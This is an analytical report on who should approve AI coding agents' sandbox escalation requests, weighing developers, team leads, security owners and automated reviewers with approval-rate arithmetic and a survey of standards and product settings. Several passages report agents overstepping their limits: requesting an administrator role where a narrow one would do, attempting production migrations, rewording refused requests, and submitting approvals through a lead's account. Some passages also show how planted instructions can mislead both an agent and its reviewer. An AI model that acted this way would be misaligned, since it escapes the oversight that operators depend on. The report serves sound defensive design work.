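# Who Should Approve an AI Coding Agent's Escalation Requests: Developers, Team Leads or Security Owners

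## Escalation requests and the people who could approve them

A coding agent uses a large language model to carry out software tasks that a developer describes in ordinary language. It reads code, edits files, runs commands and uses the team's development tools until the task is complete. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Because the agent runs commands itself, a mistaken one can delete data or send a secret to an outsider. Many vendors therefore let users approve or reject individual operations while the agent works. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found this feature in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined as of April 2026.

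The developer who runs the agent usually holds that veto, but a team lead or a security owner could hold it instead. The choice affects how much the approver knows and how long the agent waits.

### The sandbox and its edge

A sandbox limits the files, network and commands available to an agent, which can act within those limits without asking for approval. The operating system enforces the limits, so they hold even when the model misunderstands its own command. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's machine can by default write only to the current workspace and has no network access. The same limits apply to any program the agent starts, such as a package manager or a test runner. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a similar boundary for Claude Code's shell commands. The default settings restrict writing to the working directory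 but still let commands read most of the computer, including the files where developers keep cloud credentials.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets what the agent can do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. The two controls also fail differently. Claude Code checks permissions before a command runs, based on the command's text, whereas the sandbox constrains the running process. A command with a harmless name can pass the permission check and then do more than its name suggests, and then only the sandbox limits the damage.

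An escalation request is a coding agent's request to do something its current limits do not allow, or to have those limits widened. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 agent actions within OpenAI, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 reached its edge. Under manual approval, each of those 720 would have interrupted somebody. The proportion of actions that reach the edge depends heavily on how a team configures the sandbox.

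### From pause to record

An escalation request begins when the agent pauses, often because a command has failed. Claude Code, for instance, may examine the failure and propose rerunning the command outside the sandbox. The product then presents the request, normally as a prompt that shows the exact command. In the prompts that Anthropic documents, the user can allow the command once, refuse it, or in many cases allow it and save a standing rule that lets later actions of the same kind run without a new request.

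An approved command runs outside the sandbox. If OpenAI's automated reviewer refuses a request, Codex receives the reasons and an instruction not to reach the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only by a materially safer route; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. If a team turns on logging, Codex can record each decision and its result, including whether the answer came from the configuration or from the user.

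In a hypothetical example, a team runs a billing service whose database is in a cloud account. Last night's database migration, a script that changes the database's structure and adapts the existing records to it, stopped halfway. A developer asks an agent to repair it. The agent first tries to download a newer migration package, but the sandbox blocks the download because the network is off. It then writes small Python scripts to inspect the half-changed tables. Each script needs a network connection and therefore a new approval, so the agent requests a standing rule that allows every command beginning with `python`. Finally, the repaired migration fails with a permission error, and the agent requests an administrator role in the cloud account.

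The later requests have close counterparts in practice. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed all commands that begin with `python`. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations against a production database among its agents' past misbehaviours. In a case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, but it chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated reviewer stopped it.

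### Five kinds of request

Requests differ in how much power they confer and in how long that power lasts.

| Kind of request | What a yes grants | When the grant ends |
|---|---|---|
| One command outside the sandbox | A single action, such as one download | When the command finishes, although its effects may remain |
| A standing rule | Every later action that matches the rule | When somebody deletes the rule |
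| A new credential or cloud role | Powers on systems beyond the developer's machine | When it expires or somebody withdraws it |
| Access to production | Effects on the live service and its users' data | When access closes, although some damage is permanent |
| A change to the controls themselves | Different limits for all later work | When somebody restores the old settings |

The package download is the simplest case because the approver can read the whole command and judge it alone. However, a package may contain malicious code, and even a short command can have large effects.

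The Python rule grants far more than the download does, because a command that starts with `python` can delete files, copy secrets or contact any server. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules, such as one for a project's test command, and warns that a broad rule for `python` often removes the boundary. In Claude Code, a saved rule for shell commands would also remain in force after the repair, since it applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository.

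A cloud role bypasses the sandbox in another way. The sandbox restricts processes on the developer's machine, but the role determines which requests the cloud provider accepts from whoever holds it. Just-in-time access, which expires automatically after a limited time, shortens the exposure but doesn't reduce what the holder can do before it expires.

Even a correct command can cause an outage if it runs at the wrong moment in production, the systems that serve real users. Anthropic sells an automated reviewer but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

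Changes to the controls include editing the agent's own permission file, disabling logs and removing a required approval. Codex keeps its configuration directory read-only even inside the writable workspace. Approving such a request changes the conditions for every later one, which an approver focused on a broken migration can easily overlook.

The administrator role in the example fits three categories because it is a cloud role, gives access to the production database, and usually lets its holder change other permissions. A team that sorts requests should therefore classify each one by the greatest power it grants, whatever its immediate purpose.

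### Who could answer

The developer knows the task best, including what the instruction meant, what the agent has already tried and whether the project normally uses that package. Wang and colleagues argue that intent can come only from the person who set the task, and that a model can at best infer it. Self-approval, in which the developer who runs the agent approves its request, also takes only seconds if the developer is at the keyboard.

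But the developer also wants the task finished, and every refusal delays it. Intent is also only part of the question, because a developer may want the migration repaired without knowing everything an administrator role permits. Trębacz and colleagues name lack of expertise as one reason users approve commands whose consequences they do not fully understand. Another is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests.

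The team lead owns the system and is accountable when it breaks. The lead may know that the invoice table also feeds the monthly accounts, or that another team plans a release that afternoon. Approval by the lead, or by a peer the lead names, brings in a second person, but that person is hardly disinterested because they have the same deadline as the developer. Leads also have other work, so the agent might wait a few minutes or half a day for an answer.

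A security owner is outside the delivery team and knows the organisation's policy, its sensitive credentials and its earlier incidents. According to OpenAI (2026), security teams need to govern what agents can access, when a person must approve, which systems agents may interact with, and which logs are available to explain their behaviour. The security owner is independent because they gain nothing from a finished migration. However, they have to learn about the task from the developer, whose account may be partial. One security owner may also serve many teams, so an answer could wait until the next day unless somebody is on call. Administrators can settle some requests in advance, as they do at OpenAI by setting limits that users cannot override.

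Products now offer a fourth option, an automated reviewer, which is a separate model that allows or blocks requests in place of a person. OpenAI's version receives a compact transcript of the session and the exact request, and returns a decision with reasons. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because developers optimise the acting agent to complete the task, and it therefore tends to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. Anthropic's version receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's explanations so that a plausible justification could not sway the decision.

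An automated reviewer is available at any hour but has little information beyond the session and the written policy. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who plants instructions for one model may mislead its reviewer in the same way. They also observed that no deployed product relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but in August 2026 Anthropic announced its automated reviewer as the default on several Claude Code plans. A session still returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

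### Deciding, submitting and executing

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person or identity can both request and authorise a sensitive action. A strict reading would bar developers from approving their own coding agents' requests. Although the agent and the developer look like two parties, the agent works on the developer's task and often under the developer's account, so the same identity requests and approves the action. An agent identity, meaning an account or credential that belongs to the agent and not to a person, would make the two distinguishable in the logs. The approval would still not be independent, because the developer wants the work done.

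Adding a second approver does not settle the matter either, because different people or agents can decide that an action should go ahead, submit the approval with a click or a command, and carry out the action. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) separates these steps in the records of Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead. Agent sessions there submitted approvals and ran merges through Manji's GitHub account. GitHub recorded the account, but no source established whether Manji or a session had made the decision.

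The same confusion could arise in the migration. The lead might agree to the administrator role in a chat message, and the developer might then click yes. The log would show self-approval even though the lead had made the decision. The opposite case is more dangerous. An agent with access to the lead's account could submit an approval that the lead never considered, and the log would show a proper second approver.

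### Two ways to be wrong

An approver can err by approving a harmful request, or by refusing or delaying a safe one. In the migration, granting the administrator role when a much narrower role would have been enough is the first kind of error, and holding up a routine package download until the next morning is the second. The miss rate measures the first kind of error as the share of harmful requests that an approver approves. The overall approval rate is a poor substitute because most requests are safe, so even a perfect approver would approve most of them.

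Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. When Anthropic's engineers tuned their automated reviewer to catch more dangerous actions, it also blocked more harmless ones. People face a similar trade-off and also add delay, since even a correct approval might take three hours to arrive.

Delay can also cause harm indirectly. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch the sandbox off or write overly broad rules. If a team sends every download to a security owner, its developers may therefore find ways to avoid asking, which leaves the team with fewer requests and less protection. Any assessment of slower approvers has to account for this reaction.

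### Merges and escalations

Software teams have long experience with requiring a second person's approval to merge code. A developer or agent proposes a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the shared code. The reviewer can read the finished change and its test results, and the team can often reverse it later. Someone approving an escalation request must judge an action that has not yet happened, from a command and perhaps some context, while the agent waits. Once approved, the action may immediately affect systems that keep no earlier version.

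Merges also take longer than most escalation requests can wait. In the later weeks of Manji's data, the median pull request took 21.7 hours from opening to merge, including time spent finishing the code. An agent that had to wait that long for a package download would be of little use. Findings about merge reviewers are therefore useful for judging whether a second person notices a fault, but much less useful for judging whether that person can do so within minutes from a single command.

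They remain relevant because a merge can trigger a deployment to production. At Bashi AI, a push to the production branch deploys automatically. If the billing team works the same way and its releases run migrations, the agent can change the live database without the administrator role. It can put the repaired migration in a pull request, and whoever approves the merge into the production branch allows the migration to run on the live database.

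## Theory: when a second approver is worth the cost

The billing team has to decide how many people must agree to its repaired migration, whether it reaches the live database through an administrator role or through a merge. A second approver takes time, refuses some harmless work and may notice nothing the first one missed. Computer security and economics both have theories of when the extra check is worthwhile, but these theories predate coding agents, so applying them to escalation requests takes some inference.

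### Two keys

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One is separation of privilege, the principle that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing only one. If the designer gives the keys to different people, programs or organisations, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people each give the correct command.

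When Clark and Wilson (1987) wrote *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, most discussions of computer security dealt with who may read secret information. They argued that a company's main concern is integrity, meaning that its records stay correct. Their policy, based on commercial data-processing practice, includes a related rule called separation of duty. In a purchasing department, for example, the clerk who orders goods does not also approve the payment, so it takes two people to get a false invoice paid. The billing team has the same concern about integrity. A migration that silently changes customers' balances may do more damage than a leak, because afterwards nobody knows which records to trust.

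A second approver protects against error, since a lead may notice that the agent has requested an administrator role where a much narrower one would do. It also protects against fraud, because a developer who wanted to use an agent's request as cover for getting customers' bank details would have to persuade someone else to approve it. Finally, it protects against credential theft, because a thief with the developer's credential can submit a request and give the developer's approval, but not the lead's. These protections depend on no single person or agent being able to give both approvals. At Bashi AI, an agent session can give both because it can use the lead's account.

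Requiring a second approver does not protect against collusion, because the two approvers can agree to lie. It is also weak against shared blind spots, because it doesn't ensure that either person understands the request. If neither the developer nor the lead knows that a cloud role includes the right to delete backups, both will approve the request for it in good faith.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and another of the eight, psychological acceptability, can count against requiring a second approver. Protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely and correctly, and an approval that takes half a day for a package download would fail that standard. Weighing the two principles requires some estimate of how often approvers are wrong.

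### Both approvals, or either one

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) asked how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. They compared two arrangements for judging projects. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau screens every project and forwards the ones it approves to a higher bureau for the final choice, so a project needs both approvals. In a polyarchy, their term for a system with several independent decision makers, a project that one firm rejects goes to a second firm, and one approval is enough.

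Let p be the probability that one approver accepts a request, and suppose that both approvers are equally good and judge independently. If both must approve, the request passes with probability p². If either may approve, it fails only when both refuse, with probability (1 − p)², so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p). These probabilities differ by 2p(1 − p), which is also the probability that the approvers disagree. As long as approvers are fallible, requiring both approvals lets through fewer requests of every kind, including safe ones.

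p is the miss rate m for a harmful request and 1 − r for a safe one, where r is the share of safe requests that an approver wrongly refuses. The examples below use a miss rate of 86.4%, which researchers measured in a controlled test, and an invented refusal rate of 3%.

| Rule | Harmful requests approved | Example | Safe requests refused | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | m | 86.4% | r | 3% |
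| Both must approve | m² | 74.6% | r(2 − r) | 5.9% |
| Either may approve | m(2 − m) | 98.2% | r² | 0.09% |

The second approval cuts the rate of harmful approvals by about 12 percentage points but nearly doubles wrongful refusals. Which effect matters more depends on the stakes, as an argument from Sah and Stiglitz shows. If two people judge every request, the choice between requiring one approval and requiring both affects only the requests on which they disagree. The team should require both if those requests do more harm than good on average, and otherwise one should be enough.

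With the example figures and one harmful request in 1,000, about one disagreement in 250 concerns a harmful request. If a safe request is worth $50 to the team, running the disputed requests is worthwhile as long as the average harmful one costs less than about $12,400. Rare harm can therefore still justify a strict rule when each instance is expensive, though this comparison leaves out the cost of the reviews.

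A team can create a polyarchy without meaning to. If the lead refuses the administrator role and the developer then asks another lead, the request needs approval from only one of the two. An agent that rewords a refused request and resubmits it has a similar effect. If an approver lets through half of all harmful requests and judges each attempt independently, a harmful request has an 87.5% chance of being approved within three attempts. Sah and Stiglitz note that a firm which cannot tell rejected projects from new ones has to judge both by the same standard. Labelling the rejected ones, they add, lets the next firm treat them differently, at some cost. Showing earlier refusals alongside a request would likewise let a second lead treat it differently from a new one.

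They also show that requiring both approvals is equivalent to letting either person veto, as long as coordination takes no time or effort. In practice, the two rules differ whenever someone is away. If the lead doesn't respond, a veto rule lets the agent proceed after, say, ten minutes, while an approval rule keeps it waiting. Saltzer and Schroeder favour waiting, under their principle of fail-safe defaults. A mistake in a system that refuses by default tends to block legitimate work, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a system that allows by default may go unnoticed in normal use.

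### Errors that approvers share

The 74.6% in the table assumes that the two approvers miss requests independently, which is rarely true of colleagues looking at the same prompt. The pair's miss rate is m1 × m2, where m1 is the first approver's miss rate and m2 is the second approver's miss rate on the requests that the first one missed. If both miss exactly the same requests, m2 is 100% and the pair is no better than one person. At the other extreme, the second approver catches only requests that the first missed. Two people who each miss 86.4% of harmful requests would then still approve 72.8% as a pair.

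So a second approver with the same miss rate helps little even in the best case. Bringing the combined miss rate below 10% would take 16 such approvers, all independent, and if each refused 3% of safe requests, together they would block 39% of them. A team that wants to halve harmful approvals with one extra person needs someone considerably better than the first approver at judging this kind of request, with an overall miss rate of roughly 43% to 57%.

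Approvers who rely on the same information tend to make the same mistakes. A team lead who reads only the developer's summary will probably repeat the developer's misunderstandings, and so will a security owner, even one who knows well what a cloud role permits. Planted instructions that mislead both an agent and its automated reviewer, a risk Wang and colleagues warned about, would cause the same kind of shared error.

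Approvers also react to each other. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, each screener sets a threshold that a project has to clear, and the best threshold is lower in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. The first screener in a hierarchy knows that the second will recheck the projects it approves, and the second knows that the first has already checked them. Lower thresholds are sensible there because two very strict screeners would reject too many good projects, but they become dangerous when one screener relies on a check that the other does not make.

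Suppose a developer misses 20% of harmful requests as the sole approver, but becomes less careful and misses 40% when a lead must also approve. If the lead misses half of the harmful requests the developer approved, the two together still miss 20%, so the lead's reviews take time without making the team safer.

### The lead who approves without deciding

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a lead might not make that check. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows much less will usually refrain for fear of choosing something worse, which leaves real authority with the subordinate.

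In their model, a superior studies the options and understands them with probability E. If so, the superior picks the best one, which is worth V. Otherwise the superior follows the subordinate, who has found a favourite with probability e. That favourite is worth a × V to the superior on average, where a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two people's interests agree. With g(E) as the cost of studying the options, the superior's expected payoff is:

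E·V + (1 − E)·e·a·V − g(E)

The superior does best by studying until the burden of a little more study equals (1 − a·e)·V. The superior should therefore study more when the stakes are higher, and less when the subordinate is well informed and has similar interests or when study is more burdensome. Aghion and Tirole name a wide span of control and urgency as two conditions that make study more burdensome.

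Both are common when leads approve requests. A lead who supervises eight developers, each running an agent, may receive dozens of requests a day from sessions the lead has not followed. Each agent sits idle until the lead answers, so the lead is under pressure to answer quickly. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is finished. The billing lead is in the same position if they first learn of the half-finished migration from a prompt asking for an administrator role. In most such cases, the log will show that the lead approved the request, although the developer made the decision.

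Rubber-stamping is rational in the basic model because even the subordinate's favourite project leaves the superior better off than doing nothing. That assumption fails for a harmful request. Aghion and Tirole consider such a case in a footnote, where one available project would cause the superior a loss. An uninformed superior can still use formal authority by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful project. This works only with what they call hard information, which the superior can easily verify.

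A lead who doesn't understand the migration could therefore ask for proof that it cannot cause the worst outcome. The developer might show a successful restore from last night's backup, or a list of the role's permissions showing that it has no right to delete. The developer's assurance that the migration is fine would be soft information, and a lead who approves on that basis is only following the developer.

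In this theory, closer supervision also leads subordinates to study the options less, because they gain less from doing so when a superior steps in more often. A developer who expects the lead to redo every judgement may stop reading the agent's commands. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, and closer checks improve behaviour. Copying customer data to a private account fits the monitoring case. Choosing a suitable cloud role is closer to their own model, because the right answer depends on details that somebody first has to work out.

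### Acting first and answering for it later

Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior may review the result and stop it. Reversing course causes a loss of its own, so the superior does so only when letting the action continue would cause a larger one. In software, this arrangement depends on whether anyone can reverse the action. The team can remove a bad package from a developer's machine, for example, but it cannot recall data that has left the company.

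In *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, Zhao and Johnson (2010) developed a similar idea for access to company data, and it is the best theoretical case for self-approval. Employees start with basic access and can escalate it without waiting for permission. The company later audits these escalations and penalises abuse. Zhao and Johnson use a game-theoretic model, in which employer and employee each respond to the other's incentives, to show that such a policy can control both excessive and insufficient access.

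*A Longer Leash*, an account of the work from Tuck, the business school where Johnson taught, cites a 2008 study that found 50% to 90% of employees at an investment bank had more access than they should have had. Developers create a similar problem when they grant their agents overly broad standing rules. Temporary access that leaves a record may be safer, even though nobody approves it beforehand.

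Zhao and Johnson warn against using escalation for a company's most sensitive information. Their case for escalation also relies on the audit finding abuse. Saltzer and Schroeder were doubtful about replacing prevention with records, because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it. An agent with an administrator role may be able to delete the logs an auditor would need.

When an agent prompted the request, the penalty can work only by making the developer read it more carefully. An employee who escalates access to look at a client's file has chosen to do so, and a penalty makes that choice less attractive. The developer in the migration did not think of requesting the administrator role and gains nothing if it causes harm. Their fault, if there is one, is approving the request without reading it carefully. Penalising the agent would not deter it as a fine or a lost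 bonus deters an employee, although the team can reduce its permissions.

That is hard to achieve when harm is rare. Suppose that careful reading takes $5 worth of a developer's time and halves the miss rate from 86.4% to 43.2%, that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that the audit finds one harmful approval in ten. Careful reading then lowers the expected penalty per request by 0.001 × 0.432 × 0.1 of the full penalty. The full penalty would have to exceed about $116,000 before reading was worth the developer's time, or about $11,600 if the audit found every harmful approval. Apart from the 86.4%, these figures are invented, and professional pride will motivate many people more than a fine would. Still, on these figures, a penalty for bad outcomes looks like a poor way to make people read prompts.

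A penalty makes more sense for something the developer clearly controls and an auditor can check, such as granting a rule for all `python` commands when the team's policy forbids it. The team could withdraw self-approval for that kind of request. A harsher penalty might lead developers to hide mistakes or refuse everything the agent asks.

### What one more review has to earn

None of these theories gives a figure at which a second approver becomes worthwhile. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) came closest in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* by weighing the gains from more extensive evaluation against its cost, and a team can do the same for a single kind of request. The calculation needs eight quantities. Only the first miss rate was measured, and the other values are invented for illustration.

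| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of requests that are harmful | 0.001 |
| H | Harm if a harmful request runs | $100,000 |
| m1 | First approver's miss rate | 0.864 |
| m2 | Second approver's miss rate on what the first missed | 0.5 |
| r1 | First approver's wrongful refusal rate | 0.03 |
| r2 | Second approver's wrongful refusal rate | 0.02 |
| c | Cost of one review by the second approver, including the wait | $20 |
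| B | Value of the work that a safe request allows | $50 |

With one approver, the team's average loss from harmful requests is q·m1·H per request. A second approver reduces this to q·m1·m2·H, so the gain is q·m1·(1 − m2)·H.

The second approver sees only the requests that the first has approved. These consist of the harmful ones that slipped through, q·m1, and the safe ones that the first approver rightly accepted, (1 − q)(1 − r1). Each takes a review that costs c. The second approver also refuses a share r2 of the safe ones, and the team loses work worth B each time. A second approver is therefore worth adding when:

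q·m1·(1 − m2)·H > [q·m1 + (1 − q)(1 − r1)]·c + (1 − q)(1 − r1)·r2·B

With the example values, the gain is 0.001 × 0.864 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $43.20 per request. The cost is 0.969894 × $20 for reviews plus 0.96903 × 0.02 × $50 for lost work, or $20.37 in total, so the second approver is worth adding. Almost all of the cost comes from reviewing safe requests, and less than two cents comes from reviewing harmful ones.

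| Harm | Second approver's miss rate on what the first missed | Gain per request | Cost per request | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | $43.20 | $20.37 | Yes |
| $1,000 | 50% | $0.43 | $20.37 | No |
| $100,000 | 86.4% | $11.75 | $20.37 | No |
| $100,000 | 95% | $4.32 | $20.37 | No |

If the harm is only $1,000, the review costs almost fifty times what it saves, and about one request in 21 would have to be harmful for it to break even. The third row describes a second developer who judges as poorly as the first, but independently. Adding that developer is worth the cost only when the harm exceeds about $173,000, compared with $47,000 for an approver who catches half of what the first one missed.

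The last row could describe the overloaded lead in Aghion and Tirole's theory. A lead who examines one request in ten, and catches half of the harmful ones among those, misses 95% of harmful requests overall. A quick click costs less than a proper review, but the $20 also has to cover the agent's wait, which is most of the cost if the lead is in a meeting. Delay can also reverse the first result. If a review and its wait together cost more than about $43.50, even the approver who catches half of the missed requests is no longer worth adding at a harm of $100,000.

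Standing rules need a separate calculation because the team pays for one review but the rule applies for months. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as a standing rule does. If a rule covers 200 later actions and one in 1,000 is harmful, there is an 18% chance that it covers at least one harmful action. The gain from a second approver then rises to about $78, against a cost of about $20, even when the harm is only $1,000. This assumes that refusing the rule stops the harmful action. If the same action comes back as an ordinary prompt, which the developer approves 86.4% of the time, the gain falls to about $11.

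The inequality also assumes that people keep submitting their requests even when review is slow. The better the first approver, the less avoidance a team can tolerate. The careful developer misses 20% of harmful requests, and a second approver who catches half of those would reduce the misses to 10%. But if the extra approval leads people to bypass review for 11% of harmful requests, as much harm gets through as with the developer alone. With a developer who misses 86.4%, avoidance would have to reach 76% to cancel the benefit, because the original check stopped so little.

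The same calculation can help choose between a lead and a security owner. Suppose a lead misses 70% of the harmful requests the developer approved and costs $20 per review, while a security owner misses 40% but costs $60 because the wait is longer. With the other values unchanged, self-approval is cheapest when the harm is below about $79,000, adding a lead is cheapest from there to about $150,000, and adding a security owner is cheapest above that. These thresholds depend on invented figures, and a security owner who answered within minutes would be the better choice at a much lower level of harm.

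## What standards and products say about who may approve

If the billing team decides that someone besides the developer should approve the administrator role, it needs to check two things before making this a policy: whether a standard it must meet already specifies who must approve, and whether its tools can send the request to anyone else. Standards mostly leave the choice to the organisation. Coding agents are more restrictive. An administrator can decide in advance what a developer may approve, but a live request goes either to the developer or to an automated reviewer.

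### Standards that call for a second person

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, which US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Control AC-5, Separation of Duties, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separate people, and to set access rights to match. NIST gives examples, such as keeping the people who administer access controls away from the audit logs, but it does not prescribe a list. The billing team's developers could therefore approve their own agents' package downloads and still comply with AC-5, as long as the organisation has not listed such approvals as a duty to separate.

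Control AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, is stricter because the system itself must block certain privileged commands or other actions until two authorised people have approved them. NIST again lets the organisation choose the actions. It suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder and advises organisations to consider the risk of delay where public safety depends on an immediate response. AC-5 is in NIST's standard sets of controls for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, but AC-3(2) is in none of the standard sets, so most organisations that apply it have chosen to. Because the control requires two people, an agent's request and its developer's approval would count as only one authorisation, and a second person, such as a lead, would also have to approve.

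Many software companies care more about SOC 2, a report in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Criterion CC8.1 covers changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. The company must authorise, test, document and approve these changes, among other steps, but it need not have two people review them. The auditor examines the controls the company has described, so a company that promises a lead's approval for every production change must produce those approvals. If developers can approve low-risk changes, the company must convince the auditor that its other controls are enough. For a company such as Bashi AI, which was preparing for SOC 2, a record that shows only which account approved a change is weak evidence.

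The most specific of these standards is the source track of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation for protecting software from tampering. At Level 4, the highest, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch before it is merged. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an automated reviewer doesn't count. The two may be the person who uploads the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

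SLSA does not specify how to count a developer whose agent wrote the code. If the agent pushes its work under the developer's account, the record shows a human uploader, and only one other person has to review the change. If it pushes under an agent identity, the uploader is not a person, and on a literal reading two people have to review. The source track covers only changes to source code, so it applies to the repaired migration once the agent puts it in a pull request, but not to the administrator role.

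None of these standards requires the second person to be a team lead or a security owner. Two developers on the same team could satisfy SLSA Level 4 by approving each other's changes.

### Cloud roles that expire

The team can buy a product that adds a second approval for the administrator role. Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management and Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager both provide just-in-time access. An administrator decides in advance who may request which role and for how long. Google calls these settings an entitlement.

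| | Microsoft Entra | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| May requesters approve their own requests? | No | No |
| Who approves by default? | Nobody, until an administrator turns approval on. For directory roles, senior administrators then approve unless the organisation names others | Whoever the entitlement names. An administrator can also set it to need no approval |
| How many approvals can it require? | One, from any of the named approvers | Several, in up to two successive levels, on higher security tiers |
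| Who approves for an agent identity? | An administrator assigns the role for a limited time, because a non-human identity cannot activate one on request | Whoever the entitlement names, as for a human requester |

Both products compare identities to stop requesters from approving their own requests. A coding agent that uses the developer's account makes its request in the developer's name, so the developer cannot approve it. With Google's product, the agent could instead make the request under its own identity, and the developer could then approve it if the entitlement names them as an approver. Developers can therefore approve their own agents' requests unless the team keeps them off the approver list for those agents.

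As with any just-in-time access, the approval covers the role, not what the agent does with it. Someone who wants to judge the repaired migration has to review it in the pull request or at the agent's own prompt.

### Who answers a request from Codex or Claude Code

Both coding agents separate the limits that an administrator sets from the answers that a user gives during a session.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
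|---|---|---|
| What decides when the agent asks | `approval_policy` | The permission mode, together with allow, ask and deny rules |
| Who answers | The user or the automated reviewer, as set in `approvals_reviewer` | The user in Manual mode, the automated reviewer in auto mode |
| Where administrators set limits | `requirements.toml` | Managed settings |
| Can someone else answer? | No built-in setting | Only through code that the team writes |

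In Codex, setting `approval_policy` to `on-request` makes the agent ask before leaving the sandbox. With `untrusted`, it asks before running anything except read-only commands known to be safe. With `never`, it doesn't ask and works within its existing limits. A granular policy keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects the rest. As of May 2026, OpenAI documented two values for `approvals_reviewer`, `user` (the default) and `auto_review`. Administrators can restrict that choice, but they cannot name a particular team lead as the reviewer.

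But they can take some decisions away from developers. The example file that OpenAI published from its own use of Codex allows only the two sandbox modes that keep the agent confined, so no developer can switch the sandbox off. It also blocks one text-sharing website, allows a short list of destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The company varies these settings by team, user group or environment, so a billing team could have stricter limits than a team that maintains a public website.

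The automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex follows a written policy, part of which an organisation can replace with its own. Developers can also write a policy, but the organisation's takes precedence. The default policy allows low-risk and medium-risk actions and forbids critical-risk ones. It allows high-risk actions only if the user has sufficiently authorised them and no rule forbids them. If the reviewer refuses an action, the developer can select it from a list and approve it for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, taking the developer's approval into account, but can refuse again if the policy does not let users overrule it, so a security owner who writes the policy has more authority over those actions than the developer.

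Claude Code's permission mode determines both when the agent asks for approval and who answers. Manual mode sends most risky actions to the user, and auto mode sends them to the automated reviewer. `dontAsk` mode refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt, and `bypassPermissions` skips nearly all checks. According to Anthropic, administrators can disable auto mode or bypass mode for everyone. Administrators at Garner Health, which Anthropic describes as a customer, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Since 31 October 2026, Anthropic has applied settings delivered from its servers to Team and Enterprise users without an approval prompt. A security owner can use these settings to tighten limits without waiting for each developer to accept them.

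Auto mode became the default for large organisations during 2026. In August it was still optional on Enterprise plans and through cloud providers, and in October Anthropic promised Enterprise administrators an email before it became their default. By late November, Anthropic listed it as the built-in starting mode on every plan and provider, for terminal and VS Code sessions on version 2.1.283 or later. Sessions start in Manual mode instead if the organisation has Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or if the model doesn't support auto mode. Developers who have chosen another default generally keep it. An Enterprise team that installs a current version in December 2026 and changes no settings will therefore usually have an automated reviewer as its first approver.

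By default, that reviewer would stop several steps in the billing team's repair. Anthropic's list of blocked actions includes production migrations, grants of cloud permissions and merges of pull requests that no human has approved. Auto mode also sets aside broad standing rules, such as the one for every `python` command, so those commands go to the reviewer again. The developer can lift many blocks by telling the agent that the action is allowed, but must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Permission to force-push, for example, has no effect unless the developer also names the branch. The developer is still approving their own agent's request, but more deliberately than by clicking yes.

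Administrators need to distinguish two kinds of block that are harder to lift. A hard deny is an instruction to the automated reviewer never to approve an action, such as sending secrets outside the company, and organisations can add their own. Anthropic explains that a developer can still run the action by leaving auto mode or typing the command themselves. A deny rule applies in every permission mode, including bypass mode, except for some calls that an installed add-on (a mod) can approve. A deny rule is therefore the better choice for a security owner who does not want developers to approve an action. Neither kind of block limits what developers do in their own terminals, so a limit on the administrator role also has to be set in the cloud account.

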